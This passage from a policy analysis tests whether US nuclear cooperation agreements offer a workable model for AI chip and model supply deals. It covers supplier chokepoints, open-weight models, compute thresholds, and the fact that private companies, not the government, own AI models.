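Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right, because they measured different things. Miller left out research reactors such as CIRUS. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. Research reactors and training may help a country build a bomb, while a power programme makes it easier to monitor and pressure that country.

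Miller gives two reasons for expecting this. A power programme involves regular foreign purchases and visible sites, which give intelligence agencies more to observe. It also makes sanctions more damaging, since the country may lose its fuel or its next reactor. In 1975 South Korea was buying a reprocessing plant from France while secretly working on weapons. The United States threatened the financing of South Korea's second American reactor and the wider alliance, and South Korea cancelled the French plant in early 1976.

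For AI, this favours supply that the recipient must keep renewing, such as hosted access or yearly chip purchases, over a single transfer of weights or training methods. Even a well-designed bargain depends on who governs the recipient later. FAS's *Nuclear Cooperation Agreements and Nonproliferation* lists pre-revolutionary Iran among former 123 partners. The wider regime is also under strain. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document.

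A narrower version of the premise holds up. Nuclear supply probably slowed the spread of weapons when it came with inspections and continuing dependence on the supplier, but it sometimes contributed to that spread when those conditions were missing.

### Premise 2: the supplier holds a lasting chokepoint

The United States lost its control over nuclear supply within a generation. By 1982, France could replace it as Tarapur's supplier, and the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Reconsidering US Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (2020) describes the United States as "increasingly on the outside looking in" on civil nuclear projects. American rules kept much of their force because other exporters adopted them. In 1992, for instance, the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the full-safeguards rule that Congress had passed in 1978.

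The supply of AI hardware is more concentrated than the supply of nuclear goods. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips each depend on a single company. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the best chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90 percent of those chips.

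Computing power is also concentrated. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. The shares come from the research group Epoch AI's data on large computing clusters. The data cover only part of the world's chips, so they are more reliable for proportions than for totals.

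Chips also become outdated much faster than reactors. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading AI cluster, which cost about $3 billion in 2025, will cost $20.6 billion in 2028. A country that bought the leading cluster in 2025 and then lost its supply would, three years later, have a cluster that cost about a seventh as much as the new leader's and used less advanced chips. A reactor bought thirty years ago still produces roughly what it did when it was new. An AI supplier can therefore renew its influence every few years, which a reactor builder cannot do.

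Horowitz and Kahn reply that the lead is temporary. Smugglers already get chips into China, and export controls give Chinese firms a reason to develop their own. The supplier may also relax its own controls. In December 2025 President Trump announced that American firms could sell some high-end chips to China in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025).

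The more serious weakness is in models. Abecassis and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that open-weight models generally trailed closed ones by more than six months, but by about three months for some abilities. The lead was still short in mid-2026, when the best Chinese models could reportedly do most of what Fable 5 did. A supplier that refuses to give a government today's best closed model may therefore be withholding abilities that anyone can download within a year.

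Abecassis and colleagues expect the gap to widen, because security agencies will press developers not to publish weights once models become dangerous enough. That would keep American models closed, but the strongest open models are Chinese, so the Chinese government would have to apply similar pressure for the prediction to hold.

How much the delay matters depends on what the supplier wants to prevent. Horowitz and Kahn note that even one crude nuclear weapon gives a country most of the strategic value of having them, whereas AI's usefulness grows gradually with its capability. They add that slightly older open models may be good enough for most military work, including logistics and intelligence. Restricting chips can therefore keep a country behind the frontier for years, but it delays that country from reaching any given level of ability for much less time.

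### Premise 3: recipients want supply more than a capability of their own

Most countries with reactors buy their fuel and do not enrich uranium, which suggests that many governments will accept dependence if supply is reliable. But some of America's closest partners wanted enrichment or reprocessing technology too, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), Washington has worked for decades to keep it from them. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the main suppliers to stop selling these technologies to any country that did not already have them, but they could not agree to do so.

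European governments had already found a way to avoid depending on US enrichment. In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed a treaty to enrich uranium together, and their company, Urenco, became one of the world's largest suppliers. Their choice soon looked sound, because the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped taking new enrichment orders in 1974. But the project also unintentionally helped Pakistan build a bomb. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the early 1970s, took home centrifuge designs that became the basis of the country's weapons programme.

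Abecassis and colleagues want mid-sized countries to do something similar with AI, though their own precedents are Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN. They argue that a country relying on American or Chinese models may lose access, have its data copied, or face worse prices, while one that avoids those models may fall behind economically and militarily. Training a frontier model is too expensive for any mid-sized country alone, so members would share the fixed cost and guarantee each other access to the model.

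The available resources are considerable but scattered. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips, and the European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. The EU has committed more than €20 billion to these projects, close to the projected cost of a single leading cluster in 2028. Abecassis and colleagues argue that partners could compensate with better methods and a narrower focus.

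They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties to countries outside the United States and China. That figure includes people born elsewhere who now work in America, so it measures how many researchers a partnership could try to recruit and is weak evidence of how many would come.

The plan also depends on American technology, since most of the chips in European data centres are American designs. Washington could restrict these chips, though Europe could respond by restricting lithography machines. A joint project would therefore give its members more bargaining power, but they would still depend on the supplier.

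American conduct affects how many governments want such a project. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that the Biden administration's diffusion rule gave 18 close allies preferential access. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models covered every foreign national, including those allies' citizens. A government that saw this would reasonably trust a promise of preferred status less.

O'Keefe accepts that supply has to be attractive. In *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024), a podcast interview, he calls it potentially unrealistic, and in some sense immoral, to expect other countries to follow American rules without an incentive. China offers aid with fewer conditions. *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, supports his plan but suggests inviting countries that could one day make their own chips and models, even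 if they do not fully share American values. Refusal by these countries would do the most damage, and they also have the least reason to accept limits.

China is unlikely to join as a recipient. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not sign any agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington would have to threaten China's trade to obtain mutual limits. A 123 agreement could not offer China parity, because it assumes that one side supplies and the other buys.

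The premise is most plausible for smaller countries that could not build a frontier model even with partners, and least plausible for the Gulf states and the larger European economies, which have the money or the engineers to try.

### Premise 4: governments can tell dangerous use from peaceful use

The enrichment level of uranium is an unusually clear measure. Governments treat uranium enriched to 20 percent or more as highly enriched, and an inspector can check the level with an instrument. The level does not show a country's intentions, as the arguments about Saudi enrichment demonstrate, but both sides can write it into an agreement as a number.

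AI has no obvious equivalent of "weapons-grade" material, according to *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, which Hatz co-wrote. O'Keefe concedes that AI models have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Researchers have proposed several substitutes for the "weapons-grade" category.

The most common substitute is the computing power used in training. Belfield prefers it because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, when someone may already have stolen or used it. It also leaves ordinary business unaffected. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024), which Belfield co-wrote, estimates that the best AI chips made up less than 1 percent of advanced chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

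*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would set a computing limit and enforce it by tracking chips. By the paper's own account, better development methods would make the limit less effective.

Supporters of computing limits disagree on whether the limit should rise or fall. Belfield expects it to rise, so that it covers only the few largest models. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, and Belfield cites a forecast that a run of 2 × 10^29 will be possible by 2030. A limit fixed at 10^26 would then cover any model trained with at least 1/2,000 of that computing. But a treaty meant to stop dangerous abilities would have to lower its limit as training becomes more efficient.

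Other proposals rely on more than one number. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) would also have developers attest to a model's size and type, the safety tests it has completed, and any limits on where and how customers may use it. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* favours "if-then commitments", under which development continues freely until tests show a dangerous ability that the parties named in advance. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that independent auditors could check.

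Such schemes could work reasonably well for a promise not to train certain models. They are much less suited to a promise of peaceful use, because the same ability often serves both peaceful and harmful purposes. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software for engineers to repair can also find it for an attacker, so whether the use is peaceful depends on who asks and what they do with the answer.

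A provider of hosted access has some evidence of this, but loses it once the weights leave its servers. Sastry and colleagues list the release of weights as one limit of their comparison between chips and uranium, because it has no direct nuclear parallel. They add that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation.

This is the weakest of the five premises because a 123 agreement can rely on banning an activity and measuring a material, while an AI agreement would mostly have to rely on classifying customers.

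### Premise 5: the supplier's government can speak for the supplier

The US government owned the uranium it promised to Turkey in 1955. The 1954 Act kept all enriched uranium in the country under government ownership, and Congress did not allow private ownership until 1964. Private firms such as General Electric and Westinghouse built reactors from the start, but the government controlled the fuel they used.

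AI companies own their models and sell their own chips and services. The US government can stop those sales, as it did in June 2026, but it has no comparable stock to offer. If it promised a partner ten years of access to frontier models, which is the part of the bargain that recipients care about, it would have to buy that access, pass a law requiring companies to provide it, or hope that companies kept providing it. A company might raise its prices, withdraw an old model or go bankrupt without breaking any promise of its own.

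Nuclear trade had some of the same difficulty once companies owned the fuel, but a 123 agreement promises only permission to trade. An AI agreement could do the same and leave price and quality to contracts.

Belfield proposes a more ambitious solution, in which the United States and its allies would join the leading companies in one partnership to train frontier models. Governments would then have a direct share in the product and could promise access to it. O'Keefe, by contrast, writes that Chips for Peace would work best if private companies did most of the development, because governments find it easier to regulate companies than to restrain their own programmes.

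The American government may also be divided, as the Trump administration was over the Gulf deals, according to Just Security. Officials most worried about China had doubts about the scale and speed of the deals, while those closer to the technology industry feared that buyers would otherwise turn to Chinese suppliers. A partner would need to know which view would decide its licences, and a binding agreement would settle that better than the present announcements.

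A 25 percent share of chip sales to China would also give Washington a financial interest in approving them. The Commerce Department, which licenses AI chips, runs the programme that promotes American AI abroad. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the regulatory work to the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could then refuse fuel for Tarapur even when the president wanted to send it.
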